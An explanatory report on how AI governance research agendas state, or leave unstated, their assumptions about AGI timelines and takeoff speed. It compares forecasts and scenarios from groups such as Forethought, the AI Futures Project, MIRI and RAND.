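# How AI governance research agendas state their assumptions about timelines and takeoff

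## What timeline and takeoff premises are

AI governance research studies how governments, companies and international bodies can steer the development and use of AI. Research groups publish agendas that list the questions they think most urgent, and papers that propose laws, treaties or institutions. Much of this work prepares for AI systems more capable than any that exist today, so its usefulness depends partly on when such systems arrive and how fast the world changes once they do. Some authors give dates and probabilities for their assumptions about this timing and speed, while others sort their questions by scenario or name no date.

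Suppose a group proposes an international inspectorate for the largest AI data centres in December 2026. Governments need two years to negotiate the treaty and two more to ratify it, and the new body needs another two to hire inspectors and gain access to its first sites, so inspections begin at the end of 2032. If AI that can do most skilled work arrives in 2029 and upends armies and economies within a year, the inspectors start about two years too late to matter much. If the same AI arrives in 2029 but its effects take until 2045 to spread, the inspectors miss the start but are at work for most of that period. If no such AI arrives before 2045, the inspectors have time to spare, but by then the treaty may describe data centres that nobody builds any more. A funder who expects an upheaval in 2029 would do better to pay for a project that takes six months.

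In this report, a premise is an assumption about timelines or takeoff that the value of a piece of research depends on, whether or not the text states it. The inspectorate proposal has premises about the year of arrival and the speed of what follows.

### Terms

A timeline is a belief about when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. It is most useful as a probability distribution over years. A planner can judge how seriously to take the early case from a forecast that gives an event a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045, but not from an estimate of "about 2045".

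Takeoff is the speed and manner in which AI capability and its effects grow once AI reaches roughly human level. The two can grow at different speeds. For example, a company may have a far better model long before hospitals or factories reorganise around it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people at most cognitive work. Authors set the threshold differently, and some people trying to build AGI have not settled on one. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google's AI laboratory, calls AGI the laboratory's long-term goal, although the exact definition remains unsettled. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of a major historical transition, such as the industrial revolution. Because this definition depends on AI's effects rather than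 its abilities, converting a date for AGI into a date for transformative AI requires a view on takeoff.

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing the research that improves AI. The phrase comes from the early computer scientist I. J. Good. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes his 1964 prediction that after the first smarter-than-human machine "the intelligence of man would be left far behind." One proposed mechanism is the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms and the resulting better AI improves them further, without more hardware. People who believe in this loop tend to expect it to take only months, because it doesn't require building a chip factory first. Companies more often speak of recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term they use loosely for anything from AI that helps engineers debug the next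 model to AI that runs the whole research process alone.

A premise is an assumption that a plan is built on, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen, which anyone can later check against events. A researcher who thinks AGI by 2029 is only 10% likely may still write a plan for that case, because it would be so bad or because nobody else is preparing for it. The forecast is then 10%, and the premise is AGI by 2029. A scenario is a described course of events used for planning, with or without a probability. Company goals can also be mistaken for forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's aim for an automated AI researcher. A company can aim for a date without thinking it will probably meet it, so an agenda that cites this date as a forecast adds a judgment of likelihood that OpenAI did not give.

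### AGI soon, slow change afterwards

People who expect AGI early don't necessarily expect a fast takeoff after it. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that views on the two have diverged. A decade ago, she wrote, debates about extinction risk from AI often centred on whether AGI was more than a century away or might come within 20 years. Now even relative sceptics often expect it within five or ten years. She suspects that many of those who are unworried expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the real world.

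To compare views, Cotra holds the timeline fixed. She supposes that in 2028 AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year.

On the classic fast view, automated AI research sets off an explosion in software that produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology barely changes. Physical technology then makes what would have been centuries of progress in months or even days. On what forecasters call the slow view, the feedback loop also has to include making chips and the machines that produce them, so growth is more gradual and outsiders see signs of it earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect no takeoff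 at all. In their view, AI modestly speeds up research or merely keeps it from stagnating.

An inspectorate that opens in 2032 would be useless if the fast view is right, probably late if the slow view is right, and comfortably on time if the sceptics are right, even though all three camps agree on the same 2028 milestone. The term "slow takeoff" can also mislead, because a reader may picture decades when the author means a few years.

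Toner and colleagues explain why automated AI research might take time to affect other fields. Their report comes from a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The delay depends partly on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task. AI companies have plenty of data on how to do AI research and much less on how to run a steelworks. The delay also depends on the need for serial experimentation. In many fields, even the best experts have to use the result of each trial to design the next, and faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as a material setting. If AI systems learn new tasks from little data, and can practise in simulation or in automated laboratories, automated AI research could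 quickly produce AI that is good at nearly everything. If they need large datasets and slow trials in each new field, there will be a lag, which Toner and colleagues note governments could use to respond.

Timeline and takeoff premises are separate but related. Cotra points out that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect the first milestone later. Both premises also depend on how people define AGI. In her view, people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately forecasting a milder version of it, and this lower bar lengthens the period they expect between AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans across the board). Some apparent disagreement about takeoff is therefore disagreement about what level of capability marks its start.

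### Five questions to ask of an agenda

A reader who wants to know what an agenda or paper assumes can put five questions to it.

1. Which event does the author date, and how does the author define it? In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) was tracking a similar milestone and put it at only 43%, largely because its wording required an "autonomous" system. Everyone had read the same announcement. The doubt was over one adjective.

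2. When does the author expect the event, and with what probability? "AGI could arrive by 2030" is compatible with a 5% chance and with a 70% chance, and a funder would act differently on each.

3. How fast does change follow, and by what mechanism? The mechanism matters because it affects which policies could work. If a software feedback loop can run on the chips that companies already own, restricting sales of new ones may come too late to slow it. If the loop needs new chips and factories, the same restriction acts directly on it.

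4. Whose belief is this, and as of what date? Co-authors can disagree, and an organisation may have no common view to report. Toner and colleagues say openly that their participants held widely diverging views on how likely the extreme scenarios were. Those people met in July 2025 and the report came out in January 2026, so the discussion predates every model released this year.

5. Which proposals depend on the answers, and what are they worth otherwise? The worth of a piece of work if a given scenario comes about is its conditional value. The inspectorate has a high conditional value if change is slow and almost none if AI upends the world in 2029. Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, which a legislature could pass in a year, would keep some of its value either way. An author who gives only the favourable case has answered half the question.

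### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

No timeline or takeoff premise is so widely accepted that it can safely go unstated. In late 2026, there is disagreement even about whether AI is already accelerating AI research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development), but also finds that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. FutureSearch notes that the company's summary sheet for the model lists its danger thresholds for the automation and the acceleration of AI research as not reached. But in an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, The News International reported.

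The two statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can do much of the work without making the whole process much faster, if the remaining steps limit the speed or if each advance is harder to find than the last. The interview also came after the laboratory had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, most of them too late for the October report. Infrastructure spending could instead explain the faster releases, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on it this year. Still, someone who had seen only the interview would probably assume a faster takeoff than someone who had seen only the safety report.

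The underlying figures are consistent with both readings. The News International reports that the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary of 7 December, gives what appears to be the same number, 91.3%, as the share of changes that AI completed, which is a stronger claim. It adds that only 11.9% of requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous, meaning fewer than three rounds of human instructions. People steered, corrected or rewrote the other 88%. Huxiu concludes that humans are still doing the research, with faster tools.

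By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour; before June, their total had been below the humans'. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Each researcher was running more experiments, though researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI thinks the tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" and warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as measures like these.

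Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that AI progress had sped up noticeably since the summer, and that an important reason was AI's growing role in building the next systems, as ifeng's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reported. On 30 November, according to Huxiu, he asked the US Congress for a compulsory cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a newly trained breakthrough model for research on its successor. The proposal rests on the takeoff premise that a new model can change the pace of research within months, because so short a pause would make little difference if that took a decade.

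How much speed to infer from a given amount of automation depends on a model of how research works, and Toner and colleagues found workshop participants talking past each other because they had different models in mind. One is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of the working time and does that part *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

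1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If nine-tenths of the work is automated and done 20 times faster, research runs about seven times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to ten times, because people still do the last tenth at their old speed. Those who expect an explosion accept this arithmetic but think the automated share, *p*, will rise as better AI takes over more of the remaining work. The maximum speedup is 100 times at 99% automation and 1,000 times at 99.9%. In the variant that Toner and colleagues call a fizzle, automation also keeps rising, but the resulting research no longer improves AI enough to keep the loop going. In their "expanding pie" model, people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so research may become very fast while humans remain central to it.

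A code share of 91% fits the early part of all of these, which is why Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance. Both camps can explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a limit on general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress saw poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the fast camp sees momentum, but the slow camp answers that these tasks were the easy ones to specify and check, so automating them quickly only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

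Better measurement would help somewhat. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, argues that the existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect automation in practice or show whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to setting strategy. They warn that evidence about the most advanced of these tasks may appear only shortly before full automation. Their participants never agreed on how likely an intelligence explosion was, but they broadly agreed that one was possible and that it warranted preparation now.

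## Publishing dates and probabilities: Forethought and the AI Futures Project

In 2022 OpenAI published its plan for aligning advanced AI, or getting it to do what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagreed with the plan but strongly supported the decision to publish it. On their behalf, their colleague Rob Bensinger challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. He wrote that drafting a plan makes an organisation "concretely state their crucial assumptions in one place," even though nobody should expect events to follow it. Staff can then notice conflicts between assumptions and, when one assumption changes, work out what else has to change. The plan can branch where they are unsure.

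The challenge concerned AI companies' alignment plans and didn't ask for dates, but the same reasoning applies to governance research. A group that expects AGI by 2029 may not notice that its proposed inspectorate would open in 2032 until someone writes down both dates.

### What a reader can do with a number

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes its assumptions in enough detail for readers to change them. One milestone it forecasts is Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a simple version of this forecast that needs only three guesses. These are today's uplift *u* (how many times faster AI makes the engineers), the uplift *U* at the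 milestone, and the number of months *d* that *u* − 1 takes to double. The wait in months is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling every five months. That makes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date moves to June 2029 if each doubling takes eight months, or to May 2029 if doublings still take five months but today's uplift is 1.2. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range found in a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, although METR thought the study's figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Either change delays the date by about a year. People who know only that they disagree about "short timelines" can't tell how many years apart their estimates are.

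When a forecast is vaguer, its critics have to make it testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but the author had to turn the prediction into something that events could prove false before explaining why it was unlikely to come true.

Readers can also check published dates and probabilities against later events, which they can't do with an agenda that says only that AGI may come soon. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared published forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, made the largest errors. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only a little.

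### Forethought's launch statement

Forethought is a small research group that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. When it launched in March 2025, it gave a modal estimate of two to eight years until AI research and development would be "mostly-automated". It also asked donors for $1–2 million, so some readers had a practical reason to want that estimate.

The founders' statement covers timing better than the other four questions, but only partly. They place the mode, the single most likely year, somewhere between 2027 and 2033. The mode gives little information about probability, since a distribution can peak in 2028 and still have most of its probability in later years. The founders write "we", and the six-year spread could reflect differences between them or a rough guess that they share.

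The forecast event is AI research being mostly automated, but the founders don't define "mostly". Some laboratories may already qualify if the measure is the share of code written by AI, but they have some way to go if it is the share of research decisions. On takeoff, the founders say only that AGI might significantly accelerate technological progress. They tell donors that Forethought concentrates more than many organisations on explosive growth and short timelines. A donor who thinks both unlikely still can't tell how much of Forethought's work would be useful if neither happened.

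### The growth argument

On the day of its launch, Forethought also released *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a long paper on problems that fast technological change could bring, from new weapons and AI-assisted coups to the legal rights of digital beings. The argument depends on parity, the point at which AI systems can together do almost all the cognitive work that human researchers do. The authors think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one. They give no probability distribution over years, but they discuss takeoff in far more detail and give a number at nearly every step.

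The paper compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these allow AI research effort to grow 25-fold each year. That is an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate, which is the basis for the paper's claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster. This difference has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as people do, its growth determines how fast the total grows.

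The authors don't assume that today's rates will last. For the decade after parity, they work through a conservative case and an aggressive one.

| Decade after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Software feedback loop | No | Yes |
| Computing power for training | No growth | 2x a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x a year | 5x a year |
| Computing power for running models | 2x a year | 2.5x a year |
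| AI research effort | 5x a year | 25x a year |
| Total rise over ten years | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

They then estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take roughly a 600-fold rise in total research effort. The match with the earlier figure of 600 is a coincidence. The estimate comes from a standard economic growth model in which discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A rough check gives a similar rise of about 500-fold, because research effort growing at 4% a year rises about fiftyfold over a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes about ten times as much effort per year.

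On this model, even the conservative case would bring more than three hundred years of progress in a decade. But the model treats research as pure thought, and real research also needs laboratories, staff and drug trials that can't be rushed. The authors reply that progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for a standstill in medicine. With so much thinking available, researchers could also plan experiments far more carefully, get more out of old data and eventually have robots run many experiments at once. To be safe, the authors round the requirement up from 600 to 1,000 and multiply it by ten to allow for physical bottlenecks, which makes 10,000-fold.

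That factor of ten is the weakest number in the argument, because the authors assume it rather than derive it. It holds only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is impossible if more than a tenth of research time goes on steps that AI can't speed up. Averaging across fields avoids this limit, but the "century" could then consist of rapid progress in mathematics and ordinary progress in biology, which might not produce the new bioweapons that the authors want governments to prepare for.

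Publishing the numbers also lets readers catch a mistake. When the paper compares AI growth with the 10,000-fold requirement, it puts the low end at ten billion-fold, but its own conservative case comes to ten million-fold. The conclusion holds with either figure, but the lower one reduces the safety margin from a million-fold to a thousandfold.

### If the feedback loop fails

Most inventions raise researchers' productivity only once. A software feedback loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, many times in a row. If the first AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation achieves only a 1.5-fold gain, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. Estimates from several areas of software suggest that doubling the effort usually more than doubles performance. On this basis, *Preparing for the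 Intelligence Explosion* gives the loop a roughly even chance of sustaining itself.

A reader who puts the chance at zero has to reject the aggressive case but can keep the conservative one, which still supports the main conclusion of a century of progress in a decade. Most of the problems the authors list also remain, because they think faster technological progress is enough to cause them. The reader does have to reject the scenario in which AI makes years of algorithmic progress in months, and parity probably also comes later. Over the coming decade, the authors expect AI research effort to grow at least 50-fold a year with the loop and at least 12-fold without it.

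Other doubts are more serious, because the whole argument fails if AI falls well short of parity, or if AI research effort after parity grows by less than about 2.5-fold a year, which is too slow to reach the 10,000-fold mark. The authors say that total research effort would still grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold. That is true, but growth would fall from 2,400% to 24% a year, which multiplies research effort by less than nine over a decade. Someone who expects a slowdown of that size should reject the conclusion, and can identify the premise they disagree with.

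### Which recommendations depend on speed

The authors argue that work on a problem is worth doing now if the problem will arrive before AI that can solve it, or if the chance to act will have gone by then. This is their answer to someone who accepts the growth argument but would still concentrate on aligning superintelligence and let it solve everything else. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize power before anyone has a superintelligence to stop it. The United States and China have reason to agree in advance to share power only while neither knows which will lead. By the same test, the authors would mostly leave nanotechnology for later, since they expect it to come late in the process.

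Takeoff speed matters to the paper's argument because some preparations are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily shorten that. The paper does not specify how short a takeoff must be for such delays to justify starting now, so a reader who expects change over fifteen years cannot tell whether a given project is still urgent.

They state clearly how some of their recommendations depend on assumptions about AI progress. They argue that machine learning researchers should organise soon to refuse as a bloc to work for reckless companies, because researchers will lose most of their influence once AI automates their jobs. Limits on claiming resources in space could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, so someone who thinks an explosion unlikely could support such a rule while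 giving up little. They also suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier to make it less abrupt. Faster algorithmic progress now would leave less room for improvement later, so the feedback loop would run out sooner. If there is no such loop, much of the case for this proposal disappears, but it would still speed up AI.

They attach no such condition to building AI tools for better reasoning, giving civil servants access to the best models, or deciding how AI should behave when its instructions conflict. Readers have to infer that these measures would probably be useful if AI develops slowly too. They say more generally that much of the preparation, like home insurance, costs little if it turns out not to be needed, but they don't say which parts. Training civil servants to use AI is cheap, but compulsory testing that delays new models, which they also suggest, could be expensive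 if the danger never comes.

### Ord's broad timelines

A year later, another Forethought publication gave a forecast that looks much less urgent. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. His threshold is AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. He chose this point because plans that produce results before it are much more valuable than plans that produce results after it.

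Ord thinks almost everyone should have a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree widely and anyone with a narrow range of dates has to assume that most of them are wrong. Many of these people are also very uncertain. His main example is Kokotajlo, whom many regard as a leading believer in short timelines. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's distribution at the time peaked in 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance of reaching it by then. His median was 2030 and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. He gave a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later.

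No single number sums up this distribution. Most people would take "four years", the distance to the median, to mean three to five, but the distribution includes a one in ten chance of less than a year and a one in ten chance of more than 25. Ord also points out that most people treat a named year as a deadline and complain once it has passed. He sees this risk for the scenario *AI 2027* because many journalists reported it as a firm prediction. Acting only on the most likely presidential term would also be a mistake, because it would rule out hedging against early arrival and using the extra time if AI comes late. Ord applies the same thinking to his own plans, including whether he still has time to write another book.

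Ord suggests that some disagreements come from people describing different parts of the same distribution. If one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says that ten or twenty years is more likely, both are right under Ord's distribution.

This explains much of the gap between his median of 2038 and Forethought's 2–8 years. The launch statement dates the automation of AI research, which would normally come before the worldwide effects that Ord dates. It also gives a mode, which comes well before the median in a distribution with a long right tail. The rest of the gap may be disagreement. Forethought said at its launch that it had no "party line", so neither forecast binds the other researchers. A funder who wants to know the premises of a Forethought paper therefore has to look for them in that paper, though many papers in the field don't give any.

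### How the AI Futures Project updates its forecasts

The AI Futures Project avoids the problem of a group view by publishing a separate distribution for each forecaster. In August Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
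| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their latest plausible dates are forty years apart. Averaging their forecasts would hide this pattern, which matters to anyone choosing between a quick project and a slow one.

Lifland and Halstead also explain where they depart from their shared model. Lifland moved his date later because an earlier version had predicted progress that was too fast and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

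The AI Futures Project tries to update its forecasts every quarter and explains the changes. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by that August. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) brought his median for Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of coding task AI could handle seemed to be doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another, more subjective reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he reduced the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage from three years of human work to one.

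The newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), responds to a METR report that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

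All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Earlier in the year, Ord had reported Kokotajlo's probability for this second milestone as 27%.

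The AI Futures Project says that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or slow down because they are not on track to align it. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, a condition that any reader interested in regulation needs to know. Although the group is open about its numbers, it made this assumption explicit only in August. Before then, its supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none.

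The detail has helped critics. Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he objects to one link in the forecast. METR studied the automation of AI research, but not whether superhuman AI researchers would soon produce AI that beats experts in other fields, where data may be much harder to collect. People with longer timelines usually dispute that link, so he thinks the report gives them no reason to change their minds about it. Because the group forecasts the two milestones separately, he can reject the later date without rejecting the earlier one.

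Other readers find separate forecasts unhelpful. One told the AI Futures Project that if Kokotajlo and Lifland can't persuade each other, studying their work gives an outsider little reason to change their views. Another pointed out in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the two forecasts had not converged even as Kokotajlo's expected date approached. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". The continuing disagreement weakens the case for trusting either of them, but a joint number would have hidden it without resolving it.

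### Do the numbers claim too much?

A date such as October 2070 looks too exact for something that nobody understands well, and the group's own record supports that complaint. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the model since April of that year had moved the median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, which is a large shift to get from better modelling. The November surprise is harder to dismiss, because when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model's distribution was probably too narrow. The forecasters looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. The measurement may be part of the cause, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

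*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecast revisions that several prominent people made in the same direction after the METR report. Their agreement is weak additional evidence, because people who respond to the same report do not independently confirm one another's forecasts.

Lifland defends making specific claims in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are more useful to think through, even when any particular one is unlikely. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same reasoning in *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario. They wrote that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could.

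AI 2027 was specific enough for Lifland and Kokotajlo to see where their predictions were wrong, which taught them more than a vague scenario would have. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Ord answers the objection with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, which is a modest claim. Publishing it is more honest about ignorance than publishing nothing, because readers given no forecast will fill in a date of their own. He warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when it's too late to do much.

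The objection is right that readers shouldn't treat the gap between November 2027 and May 2028 as meaningful when the forecaster may revise the date by a year next quarter. Authors could help by rounding to the year and printing their past forecasts beside the current one. But a funder still has to choose between a six-month project and a six-year one, and that choice implies a view about timing even if nobody states it.

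### When the reasons are sensitive

Some authors may have good grounds for keeping their reasoning private. A forecast can depend on ideas about how to build AGI, and explaining them might help somebody build it sooner. Bensinger accepted this concern in the 2022 challenge, and also the concern that a short public document can make a good but strange idea look foolish and turn people against it. Publishing a date without the reasoning could also do harm, if a government hears that AGI is two years away and decides to race to build it.

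His answer was that organisations could blur the sensitive parts and publish the rest. That works better for premises than for most secrets, because knowing that someone sees a 40% chance of AI automating research by 2028 doesn't help anyone automate it. Publishing is also less likely to start a race when AI companies have already made similar forecasts in public. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

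The AI Futures Project already works partly this way. Kokotajlo's August estimate of coding uplift drew on a private estimate by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and Halstead used unpublished test results from P-Zero Research. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* asked where to find those results and was told they weren't public yet. Outsiders can't check these inputs, but they know what they are and can give them less weight.

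This is less satisfactory when most of a forecast depends on one piece of private evidence, because readers then have little to judge except the author's reputation. The author could still publish two probabilities, with and without that evidence, which would show readers how much of the forecast they have to take on trust.

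## Organising research by scenario: MIRI, RAND and the Centre for Future Generations

The AI Futures Project publishes three forecasts because its members can't agree on one. Other groups whose members also disagree write scenarios instead. They describe several ways events could unfold and sort their questions or advice by scenario, so that readers can turn to the one they find likely. For example, a funder who is sure that the US government will take over AI development can skip the material on managing a world of lightly regulated companies.

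Scenarios also help people who disagree about the future to write together. *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project and a researcher from Forethought. The Centre explains that its first drafts assumed a state-backed race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some of the feedback pointed to a long standoff instead, so the Centre wrote both endings. In a single forecast, it would have had to choose one or assign a probability to each.

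These advantages depend on how the scenarios differ. If they differ only in how governments respond to AI, a reader who disagrees with the authors about when AI will arrive will find none that fits their view.

### Scenarios about politics

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025), an agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, sorts about 400 research questions by four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, the scenario Barnett and Scher favour, countries build the ability to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere and eventually use it, perhaps for decades. In US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. Light-Touch continues the present arrangement, in which companies lead and governments mostly stand back. In Threat of Sabotage, rival powers keep each other's AI weak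 by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

A table shows how useful it would be to answer each of the most important questions in each scenario. Knowing the trends in the computing power that leading AI systems need would be useful in all four scenarios, while knowing how the United States might turn advanced AI into a decisive advantage over its rivals would be useful in fewer. A funder can therefore see which questions are worth answering whatever governments do.

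All four scenarios assume that AI capable of catastrophe will probably arrive within years to decades, and that AI will then go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than ten years, possibly much faster. Barnett and Scher state these assumptions in an appendix on likely points of disagreement, and say they are the views of their team, not of MIRI as a whole. They give no probabilities. They warn that their plans would change if such assumptions proved badly wrong, but don't say how.

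The range "years to decades" covers both AI that arrives in 2028 and AI that arrives in 2060, but a two-year delay in building the off switch is far more dangerous in the first case. Takeoff speed matters just as much to Threat of Sabotage, which works only if countries can detect and disrupt a rival's project before it gains a decisive advantage. They might manage that if AI takes nine years to go from human-level to superhuman, but probably not if it takes a few weeks. Both speeds fit the stated premise, so a reader has to split the scenario in two to know whether work on it is worthwhile.

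None of the scenarios clearly fits a reader who expects AI to stay well short of human level for a long time. Light-Touch looks closest, but most of its questions concern modest interventions or the move to another scenario, because Barnett and Scher expect governments to step in as AI becomes strategically important. If AI progress stalled, light regulation could last for decades, and this reader would want to know how to run it well for that long.

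RAND, an American policy research organisation, leaves out more. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) arranges eight scenarios in a grid. One axis is whether a single actor leads AGI development or several compete closely. The other is the outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries or weakens both, or somebody halts its development. In "The New '90s", for example, the US government and American companies control the best AGI and the country becomes dominant again. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap, states, companies and criminals all have it, and governments struggle to cope.

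A list of key assumptions follows each of the eight stories, and all eight also rest on the assumption that AGI, defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, "is possible and will be transformative". Pavel and colleagues set no date for it. They cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines automating all human tasks by 2047, but they don't adopt it as their own forecast, and they urge policymakers to start preparing now. Even in the two scenarios without AGI, the technology does not prove too hard to build. In one, countries sign a treaty after an AI accident. In the other, China fears falling permanently behind and moves to seize control of Taiwan.

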